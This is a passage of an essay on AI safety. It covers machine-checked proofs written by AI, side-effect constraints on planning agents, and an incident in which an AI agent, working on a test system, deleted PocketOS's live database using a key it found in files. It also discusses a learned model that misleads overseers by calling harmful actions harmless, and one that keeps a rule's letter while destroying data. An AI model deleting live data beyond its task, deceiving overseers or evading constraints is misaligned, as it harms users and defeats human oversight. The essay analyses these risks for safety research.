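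People don't have to trust Claude to know that these proofs are valid. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. Proofs can also be far longer than people would write by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Other groups use similar methods on software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic code already in use into Lean, a language for checkable proofs, and had AI systems prove that it was correct.

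The proofs hold only for a model of the computer and for the property someone chose to prove. Claude's proofs assume a simplified Linux system on one kind of processor, and the libraries may have other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

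A proof that Railway's software never crashes would not have saved PocketOS's database. The software received a valid key and a valid command, and carried out the command correctly. Preventing the deletion would have required a rule that an agent working on a test system must not delete live data, and a way to enforce it. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni were working on how to specify such rules.

Proofs that are easy to produce could help with the second. Gordon's method could also use such proofs for the first full check of a plan, which her incremental algorithms could not shorten. A gatekeeper program that sits between an agent and a database and blocks forbidden commands is ordinary software, small enough to verify. The neural network that proposes the commands would remain unverified, but the proof about the gatekeeper would hold whatever the network proposed, provided the network had no other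 route to the database, like the one provided by the key in PocketOS's files.

### How much would an earlier start have gained?

The best argument for the older work is that Weld and Etzioni asked the right question early. They defined a side effect, distinguished forbidden changes from merely untidy ones, and exempted changes the user wanted. They also ended by asking how to drop the assumption that the world is static. Anyone who tried this in 2009 would soon have had to decide whether an agent should count changes made by other people, which is the sushi problem that Krakovna and colleagues studied in 2018. Alignment researchers could plausibly have had these results several years sooner.

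It is less clear that researchers would have gained much in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put side effects on alignment's agenda in 2016, and relative reachability followed only two years later, so researchers without the older definitions caught up quickly. Their method was still too slow for anything larger than a toy world. In the case of the PocketOS deletion, engineers had long known, without needing a planning paper, that a key should grant only the access it needs and that deletions should be reversible. Railway had already built both safeguards into parts of its product.

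The case against the older methods is stronger for the systems that most worry alignment researchers. A constraint does have one advantage, which is that it applies whatever the agent's goal is, even if nobody intended that goal. But Weld and Etzioni could install a constraint because they had written the planner, and the planner did not misrepresent its actions when it checked them. A neural network that has learned its goals has no comparable place to put a constraint. If the network also has to describe the effects of its actions, and it has learned to mislead people, it can describe a harmful action as harmless.

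An outside program can enforce the constraint instead, but a sufficiently capable agent may find harm that the constraint doesn't mention. An agent could obey a rule that the database must continue to exist, yet encrypt the data and throw away the password. Attainable utility preservation would do better here, because nobody could use the data afterwards, but it would need an accurate prediction of that loss. An agent that understands the system better than its overseers may be the only one able to make that prediction. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point about penalties for deception.
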